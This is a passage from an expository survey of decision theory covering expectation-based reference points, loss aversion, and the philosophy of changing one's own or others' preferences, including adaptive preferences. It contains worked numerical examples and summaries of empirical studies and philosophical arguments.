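Both plans are therefore stable, since expecting to follow either one makes her prefer to carry it out. This holds over a range of prices, not only when the price equals the mug's value. If she expects to buy the mug at price *p*, she prefers to buy it as long as 10 − *p* is at least *p* − 20, so she will pay up to $15. If she expects not to buy it, she buys it only if 20 − 3*p* is positive, which requires a price below about $6.67. Between these prices, an observer who knows her tastes and loss aversion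 can't predict what she will do without also knowing what she expects.

She may be able to choose between the plans, though. Kőszegi and Rabin define a preferred personal equilibrium as a personal equilibrium with the highest expected utility. If she knows the price, following either plan brings no surprises, so she feels no gains or losses. Buying has a utility of 10 − *p* and not buying has a utility of 0, so she should plan to buy the mug whenever it costs less than $10. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that when there is no uncertainty, choosing a preferred personal equilibrium always leads to the same choices as maximizing ordinary consumption utility. A person could still fail to buy an $8 mug if she had never considered buying one and it now felt like an unexpected expense.

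Lecture notes from Duke University (2024) break the model into steps. A person forms a plan, her expectations become her reference point, she learns which options are available, and then she decides whether to carry out the plan. A last-minute change of mind comes too late to change her reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of someone who learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get a long-expected $100. She will update her beliefs at once, but will still feel the loss five minutes later.

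If she commits long before the result, her reference point has time to adjust to her choice. She should then rank acts by V(*a*|*a*), judging each with itself as the reference point. Lecture notes from Columbia University give this version of the model, which economists call choice-acclimating personal equilibrium. Evidential decision theory has the same structure, but the objection about managing the news doesn't apply here. Taking one box can't put a million dollars in it, but committing to an act can change what a person expects and therefore how she will feel.

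This version has strange consequences of its own if loss aversion is strong. Suppose λ is 3, η is still 1, and she is offered a free 10% chance of winning $100. Its consumption utility is 10, but the expected pain of not winning, less the expected pleasure of winning, is 0.1 × 0.9 × (3 − 1) × 100 = 18. The total is −8, so she turns down a free chance of winning money because she doesn't want to get her hopes up.

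### Uncertain prices

When the shopper doesn't know the price beforehand, even a preferred personal equilibrium can differ from what she would choose on consumption utility alone. Suppose she expects the mug to be free with probability *q* and far too expensive otherwise, but then finds a price in between. With η = 1 and λ = 2, she will pay up to 10 − (10/3)(1 − *q*) dollars. If she had almost no hope of getting the mug, her limit is about $6.67. If she had an even chance of getting it free, her limit rises to $8.33, because she already partly thinks of it as hers. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect.

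The comparison effect works the other way. If she was sure she would buy the mug for $6, she will pay up to $12 when the price turns out to be higher. If she expected to pay $3, she will pay only up to $11. The lower expected price makes any higher price feel like a bigger loss, so a rumour of a sale can reduce what she is willing to pay.

She may even be worse off for having the chance to buy. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be free or to cost $5. Her only personal equilibrium is to buy it at both prices. She can't plan to take it only when it is free, since hoping for a free mug would make her want it at $5 too. Her expected utility is 7.5 − 1.25(λ − 1), where the subtracted term reflects her dislike of paying $5 when she might have paid nothing. This is 6.25 if losses count twice as much as gains, but if they count more than seven times as much, it is negative and she would be better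 off if the shop were closed.

### Do expectations set the reference point?

Kőszegi and Rabin supported their theory partly by reinterpreting earlier experiments on the endowment effect, in which people ask more for a mug they have just received than others will pay for one. Owners in these experiments probably expected to keep their mugs, so the results fit a reference point based on either ownership or expectations. The economist John List found that the effect was much smaller among experienced traders of sports cards. Perhaps these traders expect to part with what they acquire, though experience could also have taught them to ignore a reluctance they still feel.

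Later experiments changed expectations directly. In 2011, Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk, Lorenz Goette and David Huffman paid people to count zeros in tables for as long as they liked. Each person had an even chance of receiving their earnings or a fixed payment, which was €3 for some and €7 for others. Since people received the fixed payment only when they didn't receive their earnings, its size shouldn't have affected how long someone with ordinary preferences worked. But people worked longer when it was €7, and many stopped when their earnings matched it, as we would expect if they wanted to avoid disappointment.

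In the same year, Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave people an item and varied the chance that they would be allowed to exchange it. People with a lower chance of an exchange were more likely to want to keep the item. In a second experiment, people valued an item 20 to 30 percent more when they had a high probability of getting it.

These results have not held up very well. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments in 2016, including the one with the tables of zeros and one of Ericson and Fuster's. Eleven of the 18 produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. These two did not, though Ericson and Fuster's came very close. Ori Heffetz and John List also reported in 2014 that being assigned an item made people prefer it, but changing their expectations of keeping it had little effect.

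One possible explanation is that people differ in how they feel about losses. Goette, Charles Sprenger and colleagues measured these attitudes before varying expectations. Loss-averse people tended to respond as the theory predicts, while people who cared more about gains responded the opposite way. Averaging over both groups could hide the effect. This is encouraging for the theory, but we need to know a good deal about someone before we can predict how her expectations will affect her.

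Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Kőszegi and Rabin predict that a taxi driver will be more likely to go home early after an unexpectedly good morning, because she has already reached the income she expected. If she had known it would be a good day, her target would have been higher and she would have kept driving. In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng found support for such targets in the records of New York drivers. But in 2015 Henry Farber examined every taxi trip in the city over five years and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected it. Using similar records, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported in 2021 that recent earnings made drivers more likely to stop, while money earned earlier in the shift had little effect. Drivers' reference points may therefore adjust within hours.

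Loss aversion has much better support than any particular account of the reference point. Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Camerer published a meta-analysis in 2024 that combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. On average, losses counted 1.96 times as much as gains, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart published a smaller meta-analysis of risky choices the same year, with an estimate of only 1.31.

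The difference between these estimates affects the range of prices at which both of the shopper's plans are stable. The estimates usually measure the total effect of a loss compared with that of a gain, including the effect on consumption. For a shopper with η = 1 and λ = 2, that ratio is (1 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1.5, and the range runs from $10 divided by the ratio to $10 multiplied by it. A ratio of 1.96 would widen the range to between about $5.10 and $19.60, while a ratio of 1.31 would narrow it to between about $7.60 and $13.10.

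## Changing one's own preferences or one's situation

The shopper who expects to buy a mug changes what she will feel as a loss, but she likes mugs as much as before. Other choices can change the preferences themselves. Someone who becomes a parent or joins the police may end up with different values, and someone who can't get what she wants might try to want what she has.

### Organisms and agents

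*Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz 2014) compared such changes with two ways a population of animals can respond to its environment. If the temperature where prairie dogs live swings between hot and cold, the population may evolve greater resistance to the swings, or the animals may dig tunnels where the temperature hardly varies. Biologists call the digging niche construction, because the animals alter the environment that selects among their traits.

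Let w(F) be the fitness of trait F in the unaltered environment, roughly the number of offspring that an animal with F can expect. Let w′(F) be its fitness in the altered environment, after subtracting the cost of the alteration. Natural selection should favour leaving the environment alone if

w(Fᵢ) > w′(Fⱼ) for some trait Fᵢ and every trait Fⱼ

and altering it if

w′(Fᵢ) > w(Fⱼ) for some trait Fᵢ and every trait Fⱼ.

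So we compare the best trait in one environment with the best in the other. Suppose that without tunnels, animals with thick coats have 2.5 offspring on average and animals with thin coats have 2. With tunnels, thick coats yield 2.4 and thin coats yield 3. Since 3 is more than 2.5, digging should spread.

An agent seems to have a similar choice. Someone with an old car and some savings can buy the new car she wants, or she can bring herself to prefer the old car and the savings. Let u(A) be the utility of act A on her present preferences and u′(A) its utility on the preferences she could adopt. By analogy, she should keep her preferences if

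u(Aᵢ) > u′(Aⱼ) for some act Aᵢ and every act Aⱼ

and change them if

u′(Aᵢ) > u(Aⱼ) for some act Aᵢ and every act Aⱼ.

The prairie dogs and the driver both change how the available options score instead of just picking the highest-scoring one. The prairie dogs do this by changing the world, and the driver does it by changing herself. Biologists see nothing wrong in principle with the inequalities for fitness, but Schulz argues that the inequalities for utility are meaningless as they stand.

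### A common scale for old and new utilities

A person's preference profile is all of her preferences at one time. Since the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, standard theory gives no reason to use the same ones for different profiles, even if both belong to the same person.

In Schulz's example, an agent prefers outcome A to outcome D. Gamble B gives her A with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25, and gamble C reverses these chances. She then changes her mind and prefers D to A.

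| | Before the change | After the change | After the change, multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 75.25 | 0.25 | 250 |
| C | 25.75 | 0.75 | 750 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Suppose B and C are her only options. With her old preferences she picks B, which has a utility of 75.25, and with her new ones she picks C, which has a utility of 0.75. The lower number doesn't show that the change made her worse off, because multiplying all the new utilities by 1,000 raises C to 750 and leaves her new preferences exactly as they were. The theory does fix some comparisons, such as the gap between B and C, which is half the gap between A and D in every column. But this ratio doesn't tell us whether B was better for her before the change than C is after it.

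Fitness avoids the problem because a number of offspring has a natural zero and unit. Biologists need both to work out how quickly a trait will spread, while economists often need to know only which option a person likes best. Fitness also always concerns reproduction, whereas a difference in utility may reflect pleasure, ambition or a moral conviction, and one scale may not suit them all.

Standard theory therefore neither recommends nor condemns changing one's preferences to fit the world. To evaluate such a change, we have to add a way of comparing profiles, and Schulz thinks different ways are plausible in different cases. If someone's preferences reflect the pleasure she expects, we might set zero at the resting state of the brain's pleasure centres and use the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure as the unit. This scale would not suit preferences that reflect her moral views.

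A simpler addition gives the worst outcome in every profile a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. In Schulz's example, B then has a utility of 0.75 before the change and C has the same utility after it, so the change makes the person neither better nor worse off. Schulz finds the rule plausible if both profiles cover a similar range of goodness, but a person's favourite outcome may matter much more to her before a change than her new favourite does afterwards.

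The rule also makes changing one's preferences far too attractive. Suppose a pill would make a woman's present situation her favourite outcome. That situation would then have a utility of 1, and no plan for getting what she wants now could score higher, even if it were certain to succeed. The strength of her new preferences would make no difference. If the pill left her with only a faint preference for tea over coffee, a cup of tea would have a utility of 1.

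Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rule lets people change the value of things by imagining other outcomes. His character Michael keeps imagining more horrible outcomes. Suppose lemon ice cream is halfway between his worst and best outcomes, so it has a utility of 0.5. If he then imagines an outcome three times as far below the ice cream as the old worst one, the ice cream's utility rises to 0.75, though he likes it no more than before.

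Pettigrew prefers to rely on comparisons a person can make between her own desires at different times. In one of his examples, Aneri has offers to become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation suits her present values better because it gives her more freedom to direct her own work. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

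One way to put Aneri's utilities before and after her preferences change on a common scale is to find two outcomes whose value to her stays the same, and give each the same utility at both times. Even eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla don't qualify, because she will eat the ice cream as a police officer or as a conservation officer, and the value to her of being either has changed. At most, the difference in value between the flavours stays the same, which fixes the unit of her new scale but not its zero. The zero matters because her choice of job determines which later self she will become. Adding 10 to every utility of the future police officer, but not to those of the future conservation officer, could change which job is recommended.

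Pettigrew solves this problem by matching changes in utility over time with gaps between outcomes at one time. Suppose Aneri's present utilities are 7 for conservation, 4 for police work and 3 for unemployment. She judges that if she joined the police, police work would gain as much value for her as now separates conservation from unemployment, so its later utility is 4 + 4 = 8. She also judges that conservation would lose as much value as now separates police work from unemployment, so its later utility is 7 − 1 = 6. These two judgements fix the unit and zero of her later utility scale relative to her present one.

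Pettigrew thinks such judgements can be true because he regards the strength of a desire as a real psychological quantity. Someone who sees utilities as mere summaries of preferences will deny that Aneri has anything to judge. Even if she does, she has to estimate in advance how much her values will change.

### The verdict of current preferences

We don't need a common scale if we score every option, including a change of preferences, by the agent's current preferences. Suppose a woman has a project worth 10 to her if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a 0.3 chance of success. A pill would replace her wish for the project with a wish for something she already has, and she would then abandon the project.

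By her current utility, refusing the pill is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Taking it is worth 0, because she would give up her chance of success and get nothing else that she now values. She might be delighted with her life afterwards, but her later utilities don't enter the calculation. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argues that an agent whose utilities may change should maximise expected utility by her current ones.

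Poor prospects for the project don't make taking the pill any better. If the project also required effort with a disutility of 4, pursuing it would be worth 3 − 4 = −1, and she should give it up. But she could do that without the pill, and giving it up is worth 0 either way.

Taking the pill can be the better choice if it would bring her something she already values. Suppose being content has a value of *c* to her, and she would also be content if the project succeeded. Refusing is then worth 0.3 × (10 + *c*) and the pill is worth *c*, so she should take the pill if *c* is more than about 4.3. An agent who cares only about pleasure is an extreme case. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines such a woman planning a birthday dinner. She now likes fish better than steak, but she already agrees that steak would be the better dinner if she came to prefer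 it before her birthday.

Changing a preference may also help her achieve her present goals. If learning to enjoy the tedious parts of her project raised its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, the project would be worth 5 instead of 3. She should subtract something for the risk that her new taste will outlast its usefulness and compete with her other aims.

Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. If he spends time with his friend Gail, he probably will. His present preferences support the change, even though they include the attitude he wants to alter.

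More often, such preferences are a reason to resist a change. Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while a person's values stay fixed, from extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a set of values. In his example, an artist can go to art school and keep his values, or go to business school and acquire a banker's values. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the artist's best outcome (1) is to succeed as an artist with an artist's values, and his worst (0) is to struggle as an artist with a banker's values.

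| | Artist's current utility | Utility once he has the values in question |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's values | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Successful banker with a banker's values | 0.3 | 1 |

By his current preferences, he should go to art school. Voorhoeve thinks that preferences like his are central to human life. Someone who didn't mind which values she had could not be committed to a cause or a friend, because being committed to something includes wanting to go on caring about it.

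In each of these cases, we can evaluate all the options with one utility function, as long as we include the agent's later state of mind in the outcome. But the evaluation then depends only on her present values, even for years in which she may have very different ones. Pettigrew's character Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. Erik loves roller coasters now but probably won't at ninety. If he wants his older self to enjoy himself, he will keep his money. But if he just wants to ride as many roller coasters as possible in his lifetime, his current preferences favour paying for a trip that he will probably hate.

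### Giving later selves a say

In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considered someone who would rather be single if she married, and would rather be married if she stayed single. He argued that, to decide what would be best for her, she should compare how much she would favour each life while living it, and ignore how she would feel in either life about the other. On this view, if she would mildly dislike being married but hate being single, she should get married.

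Pettigrew has a similar example about a writer, Cheragh. Her novel would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. On Bykvist's approach, she should compare how dissatisfied she would be with her life if she wrote the novel and how dissatisfied she would be if she didn't, which requires measuring both on a common scale.

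Voorhoeve's artist example shows what is wrong with judging each life only by the values someone would have while leading it. On that view, business school is better than art school, by 1 to 0.8, although the artist now dreads becoming a banker, and the woman with the project should take the pill if it would make her content enough. One could say in Bykvist's defence that prudence concerns only what is good for the person, and that an artist may have other reasons to stay loyal to art. This is a fair answer for someone who would sacrifice his own interests to art. But Voorhoeve's figures are meant to represent only the artist's view of his own interests, and the artist thinks a banker's life would be bad for him.

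Pettigrew wants every self to count. Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. She should use her present beliefs, because they already take account of what she has learned, and all her selves want beliefs that are true. Her selves want different things, though, so she should average their utilities. If αᵢ is the weight of self *i*, and the weights add up to 1, the value of act *a* is

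V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*|*a*) × Σ αᵢ × uᵢ(*a*, *s*)

where P(*s*|*a*) is her present probability for state *s* on the supposition that she does *a*, and uᵢ(*a*, *s*) is the utility that self *i* in that state gives to the result.

We can apply this to Aneri, ignoring her past selves. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change, and her present and future selves both give it 7. If she joins the police, her present self gives it 4 and her future self gives it 8. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, police work averages 4α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 4α. This is more than 7 only if α is less than 1/4, so she should join the police only if her future self counts more than three times as much as her present one.

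Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further than necessary from any self's utilities. He measures the distance between two sets of utilities the way we measure distance on a map. If a compromise isn't a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to every self's utilities.

Averaging may still recommend the pill. Suppose that, on a common scale, refusing has a utility of 3 for both the woman's present self and the self she would be after taking the pill, while taking it has a utility of 0 for her present self and 10 for her later one. Averaging therefore recommends the pill if her later self has a weight above 0.3. Pettigrew can avoid this by giving less weight to selves whose values are remote from her present ones, but then the verdict depends almost entirely on the weights, on which he places few strict limits.

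Voorhoeve objects to weighting each set of preferences by how long the person has it. Suppose a man had an artist's values for 30 years and has had a banker's for 10. On this weighting, an evening class in art appreciation might improve his life even if he now sees no value in it. Pettigrew doesn't weight selves just by how long they last, but he thinks past selves can count. If someone always wanted to be a musician and now wants to study physics, Pettigrew has to explain why her abandoned wish should still influence her. Part of his answer is that she may owe something to the earlier self whose sacrifices she benefits from.

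Pettigrew also accepts an objection from Matthias Hild that the average can depend on how finely we describe the world. Suppose someone is deciding whether to adopt a child who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. Not adopting is worth 1 to her now and later, and adopting is worth 2 to her now whichever type the child is. Later, before she can tell which type the child is, her tastes will shift without her knowing why. She will then value having a child of this child's actual type at −8 and having one of the other type at 12.

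If we describe the outcome only as "adopting", her later self thinks each type equally likely and gives adopting a utility of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2. Her earlier self also gives it 2, so the average is 2 and she should adopt. If we also describe the child's type, her later self always gives the actual outcome −8. With equal weights, the average is (2 − 8)/2 = −3, and she shouldn't adopt.

Pettigrew replies that one level of description is privileged, and that we should average utilities at that level. If that level includes the child's type, the theory recommends against adopting even though both selves prefer to adopt. This is less strange than it sounds, since her later self prefers it only because she doesn't know what the child is like.

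### Choosing without knowing one's later values

To take later selves into account, we need some idea of what they will value. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't have such an idea when making some of life's most important choices. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences. Her best-known example is having a first child. Someone who can't imagine being a parent can't work out how much she would value it, so she can't calculate its expected utility.

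Paul suggests that someone deciding whether to become a parent should instead ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. An obvious objection is that other people can tell us how good an experience was without conveying how it felt. Suppose 70% of parents who were once much like her give parenthood a utility of 6, and the other 30% give it −4. Pettigrew would treat her future utility as another thing she is uncertain about and use its expected value, 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3.

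Paul replies that a person who decides this way isn't choosing authentically, because she replaces her own view of her future with statistics about strangers. People may reasonably want to make such choices from their own point of view, but a person who wants to discover what parenthood is like still has a reason to find out how many parents regret it.

How a new life will feel may not determine which option is better. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) suggested scoring options on several criteria. Suppose a woman gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, money 0.35 and the experience of parenthood 0.25. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither option, so each gets half of the weight for money. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, even if she would hate being a parent. Not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. Reuter and Messerli found that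 people often give experience a low enough weight for this method to work. Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett objected in 2021 that people may give experience a low weight only because it is hard to evaluate.

### Changing the situation instead

Many conflicts between present and future preferences last only an evening. A student who wants to revise after dinner may know that by then she will want to look at her phone instead. She could rely on resisting the temptation, try to lose interest in her phone, or leave it in another room. Her present preferences favour whichever method is most likely to get the revision done, so experiments comparing these methods can help her choose.

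Angela Duckworth and colleagues published two such experiments in 2016. In one, over a hundred high school students chose a study goal for the coming week. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to change their surroundings to keep temptations away, for instance by putting their phones out of sight. They told others to resist temptation through willpower, and gave the rest no strategy. A week later, the students who had changed their surroundings reported more success in meeting their goals than either other group. The other experiment, with college students, had a similar result, partly because those who changed their surroundings felt less tempted.

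The comparison with willpower is useful because both groups received advice, so advice alone can't explain the difference. But the students rated their own success, and the experiments lasted only a week.

In a study published in 2017, Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht repeatedly asked 159 university students about their temptations over one week, then measured progress towards their goals at the end of the semester. Students who had experienced more temptation made less progress, but how much effort they put into resisting it made no detectable difference. This fits Duckworth's results, though students who care less about their goals may also find other things more tempting.

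Experiments that recorded behaviour directly have had more mixed results. In 2018, Richard Patterson reported a trial of three software tools with students on an online course. One tool let students limit in advance the time they could spend on distracting websites. Compared with students who had no tool, those given this one spent 24% more time on the course, were 40% more likely to finish it, and had grades 0.29 standard deviations higher. Another tool offered to block distractions when students went to the course website, and a third alerted them to the time they had wasted. Neither had a clear effect. Removing a temptation may therefore help much less if a person has to decide to remove it when she is about to start work.

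Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 smartphone users in an experiment published in 2022. Over twelve weeks, people who could set their own daily limits used social media and other tempting apps for 22 minutes (16%) less a day. Like Patterson, the researchers compared this group with people who had no such tool, not with people told to use willpower.

They also paid some participants to use the apps less for three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped. The researchers concluded that the apps are habit-forming. If so, a temporary change in people's situation changed what they wanted afterwards.

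## Changing what other people want or the situation in which they choose

Parents, employers and governments also have to choose between changing a situation and changing preferences, but the preferences belong to other people. A school that wants its pupils to eat more fruit can put the fruit next to the till or try to give them a taste for it, and the pupils may not have agreed to either.

### Satisfying a wish by replacing it

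According to preference utilitarianism, an act is morally good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of people's preferences. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred is the case, whether or not the person knows or feels pleased about it. Alexandra Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a preference can therefore be satisfied in two ways. If Ann has a banana and would prefer an apple, we can give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. Most preference utilitarians consider only giving her the apple, but their principle does not favour this over changing her preference.

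Zinke argues that changing someone's preference is sometimes right. In one of her examples, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so her parents can't give her what she wants, but they could interest her in painting or sport until she forgets about singing. In another, Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea, but they can afford only one trip and insist on going together. No holiday will satisfy them both unless at least one of them has a change of taste.

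Ann may also want nobody to interfere with her dream, which is a preference about her own preferences. Zinke replies that her parents should change that preference first, starting with the highest-order one if there are several. When they then change the dream itself, Ann no longer has a preference against it. But this reply works only if removing a preference doesn't frustrate it. Ann wanted her parents to leave her preferences alone, so if past preferences count for anything, as Pettigrew thinks, her parents wronged her earlier self by changing them.

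Zinke takes another objection more seriously. She imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and replaces them with the strongest possible preferences for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. Connecting everyone to the machine would maximise preference satisfaction among existing people, so preference utilitarianism implies that we are obliged to do it. The objection assumes a common scale for old and new preferences, but preference utilitarians already need some such scale to add up different people's preferences.

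Zinke compares the machine to an example that Derek Parfit published in 1984. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You always have plenty of the drug, so you can satisfy the desire at once. In Parfit's version the injections bring no pleasure and do no harm. If a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, the drug improves yours, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which concern how one's life goes as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the drug, so on this view it doesn't benefit them. But Zinke's machine could change their global preferences too.

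To rule out the machine, Zinke considers a principle that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. This allows Ann's parents to encourage her painting. But if all that matters is the amount of satisfaction, we have no reason to favour a preference just because someone already has it. The obvious reasons for doing so appeal to autonomy, or to the idea that people should shape their own preferences. Zinke concludes that preference utilitarianism does not naturally accommodate such values, so it is at best incomplete.

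The principle also ignores who made a preference impossible to satisfy. If a government closes the universities to women, it makes their wish to study unrealistic, and the principle then seems to allow its officials to talk women out of that wish. The officials may not need to, because people often stop wanting what they can't have.

### Sour grapes

In a fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he says they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to illustrate adaptive preferences, which have changed to fit what is available. He thought such preferences create two problems for judging policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. If people adapt completely, every policy will satisfy them, so we can't use their preferences to choose between policies. And keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, although he lost interest in them only because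 he couldn't have them.

People can also adapt deliberately, like a Stoic who trains herself to want only what she can get. Elster called this character planning and didn't think it undermined her autonomy. The Stoic acts on a preference about her own preferences, whereas the fox in the fable of the sour grapes changes his mind because of a drive he is unaware of. Elster added that unconscious adaptation often goes further than necessary, and usually involves thinking less of what is out of reach. Planners are more likely to think better of what they have.

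Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the fox and the Stoic differ but finds Elster's explanation inadequate. The problem can't just be that the fox adapts unconsciously, since people also get hungry without deciding to, and wanting food doesn't undermine their autonomy. Control by a higher-order preference isn't enough for autonomy either. In an example from Marilyn Friedman, a woman has been raised to want to be an obedient wife, so she suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. She would arguably be more autonomous if she acted on that wish and gave up her ideal of obedience.

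Colburn thinks the fox's preference is defective because its explanation has to stay hidden from the fox. If the fox realised that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, they would probably stop seeming sour. The Stoic can know why she stopped wanting something and still not want it. We can apply the same test to influence by other people, such as an advertisement that works only on viewers who don't understand how it works. Colburn also mentions someone who can't change her own character and asks an expert in covert techniques to do it for her. This can still be character planning, because she openly decided to change.

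Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with preferences that have hidden causes. Bruckner defends many of the adaptive preferences that other philosophers consider irrational and judges them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. Suppose an injury forces a runner to take up swimming, and she comes to prefer it. If she is glad of this preference when she thinks it over, it seems as good a guide to her life as any other. However, Friedman's obedient wife might also endorse her preferences on reflection. Bruckner accepts that his test needs a better account of what reflection must involve.

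*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* instead argues that some adaptive preferences rest on a mistake in reasoning, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preferences. For example, someone who didn't get a job she wanted for its independence might decide that her present job offers more independence. If she now uses "independence" to mean a short commute, she has made a mistake that the swimmer hasn't.

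Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have used adaptation to argue against judging people's welfare by how satisfied they are. Sen cited a 1944 survey of an area near Calcutta, done the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Nussbaum described Jayamma, a woman in Kerala who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln. She earned less than the men and had no chance of promotion, but she didn't complain because she saw this as the way things were. Sen and Nussbaum propose that governments look at people's capabilities, which are what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can get enough food or choose their work.

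The survey doesn't show that the widows had adapted their preferences, since they might have wanted better health but seen no point in complaining. Jayamma's acceptance may also reflect good judgement about her own situation. *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's well-being from those that are an unreliable guide to justice, and argues that only the first kind are irrational. Jayamma may be right that she had no better job available, but her acceptance isn't evidence that her wages were fair.

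Improving people's opportunities raises a similar difficulty. If Jayamma got a better job, her preferences would probably adapt to it too. We would then need a reason to trust her approval of the new job more than her acceptance of the old one.

### Improvements that can't go in a circle

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks such a rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes. In his model, a person's preferences depend on what she has been consuming. They are adaptive if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* while accustomed to *x*, she still prefers *y* to *x* after becoming accustomed to *y*. Fixed preferences are a special case.

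For example, suppose coffee with no sugar is worth 6 to someone who is used to it, and each spoonful reduces its value by 2. If she is used to a different amount of sugar than the coffee contains, its value also falls by the square of the difference in spoonfuls.

| | Three spoonfuls | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to three | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Used to two | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Used to one | −4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
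| Used to none | −9 | −2 | 3 | 6 |

A coffee drinker who is used to three spoonfuls of sugar prefers three to none, with utilities of 0 and −3. If she is used to none, she prefers none. But she would willingly cut down from three to none one spoonful at a time, if she got used to each amount before the next cut. No series of steps that she would prefer at the time leads back to three, so in this sense coffee without sugar is better for her.

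Von Weizsäcker calls a series of such steps an improving sequence. He proves that if preferences are adaptive, no improving sequence can return to where it started. He also assumes that preferences are continuous, that more of every good is better, and that people's preferences can differ with their habits only in certain ways.

The proof is much simpler if we assume that an option has the most utility for someone who is used to it, as in the table. Each step in an improving sequence then raises her utility, and getting used to the new option either raises it further or leaves it unchanged. Her utility is therefore higher at the end than at the start, so she can't be back where she began. This proof requires a common scale for utilities before and after her habits change, while his longer proof uses only the order of her preferences.

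Adaptive preferences aren't enough without the other conditions. Suppose there are only three options, and a person used to A ranks them B, A, C, from best to worst. If she were used to B, she would rank them C, B, A, and if she were used to C, she would rank them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, but she would move from A to B, from B to C and then back to A, and consider each move an improvement.

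Von Weizsäcker also proves a theorem in the other direction. Suppose improving sequences are never circular, and what a person ends up buying at constant prices doesn't depend on her original habits. Then her preferences are adaptive, and there is a fixed function V for which V(*y*) is greater than V(*x*) exactly when an improving sequence leads from *x* to *y*. In the coffee example, V is 0 for three spoonfuls, 2 for two, 4 for one and 6 for none. We can therefore rank the options without referring to her habits, although her preferences at any time depend on them.

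Economists can test the theory's predictions that people tend to want more of what they have been consuming and that they respond more to a price change the longer it lasts. In one version of von Weizsäcker's model, when the price of one good rises by 10% relative to another, a person at first buys about 5% less of it relative to the other. The reduction eventually reaches about 10%, because she gets used to consuming less of the good.

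Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, objects that people can also get used to things that are bad for them. Suppose the columns of the table stood for no cigarettes, five, ten and twenty a day. Someone might then prefer each increase when it was offered, so V would rank twenty a day highest. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose an improving sequence over staying where they are, even knowing that their preferences will change. This is plausible for learning the piano, but a non-smoker who could see the whole sequence in advance would probably refuse the first cigarette.

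Vanberg also worries that the theory could justify coercion. If V shows that coffee without sugar is truly better, a government might ban sugar, even though people used to three spoonfuls would object. Von Weizsäcker describes a free choice as legitimate simply because a person made it. Vanberg replies that if this is what matters, we can let people choose without deciding which option is truly better for them.

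### Defaults, information and persuasion

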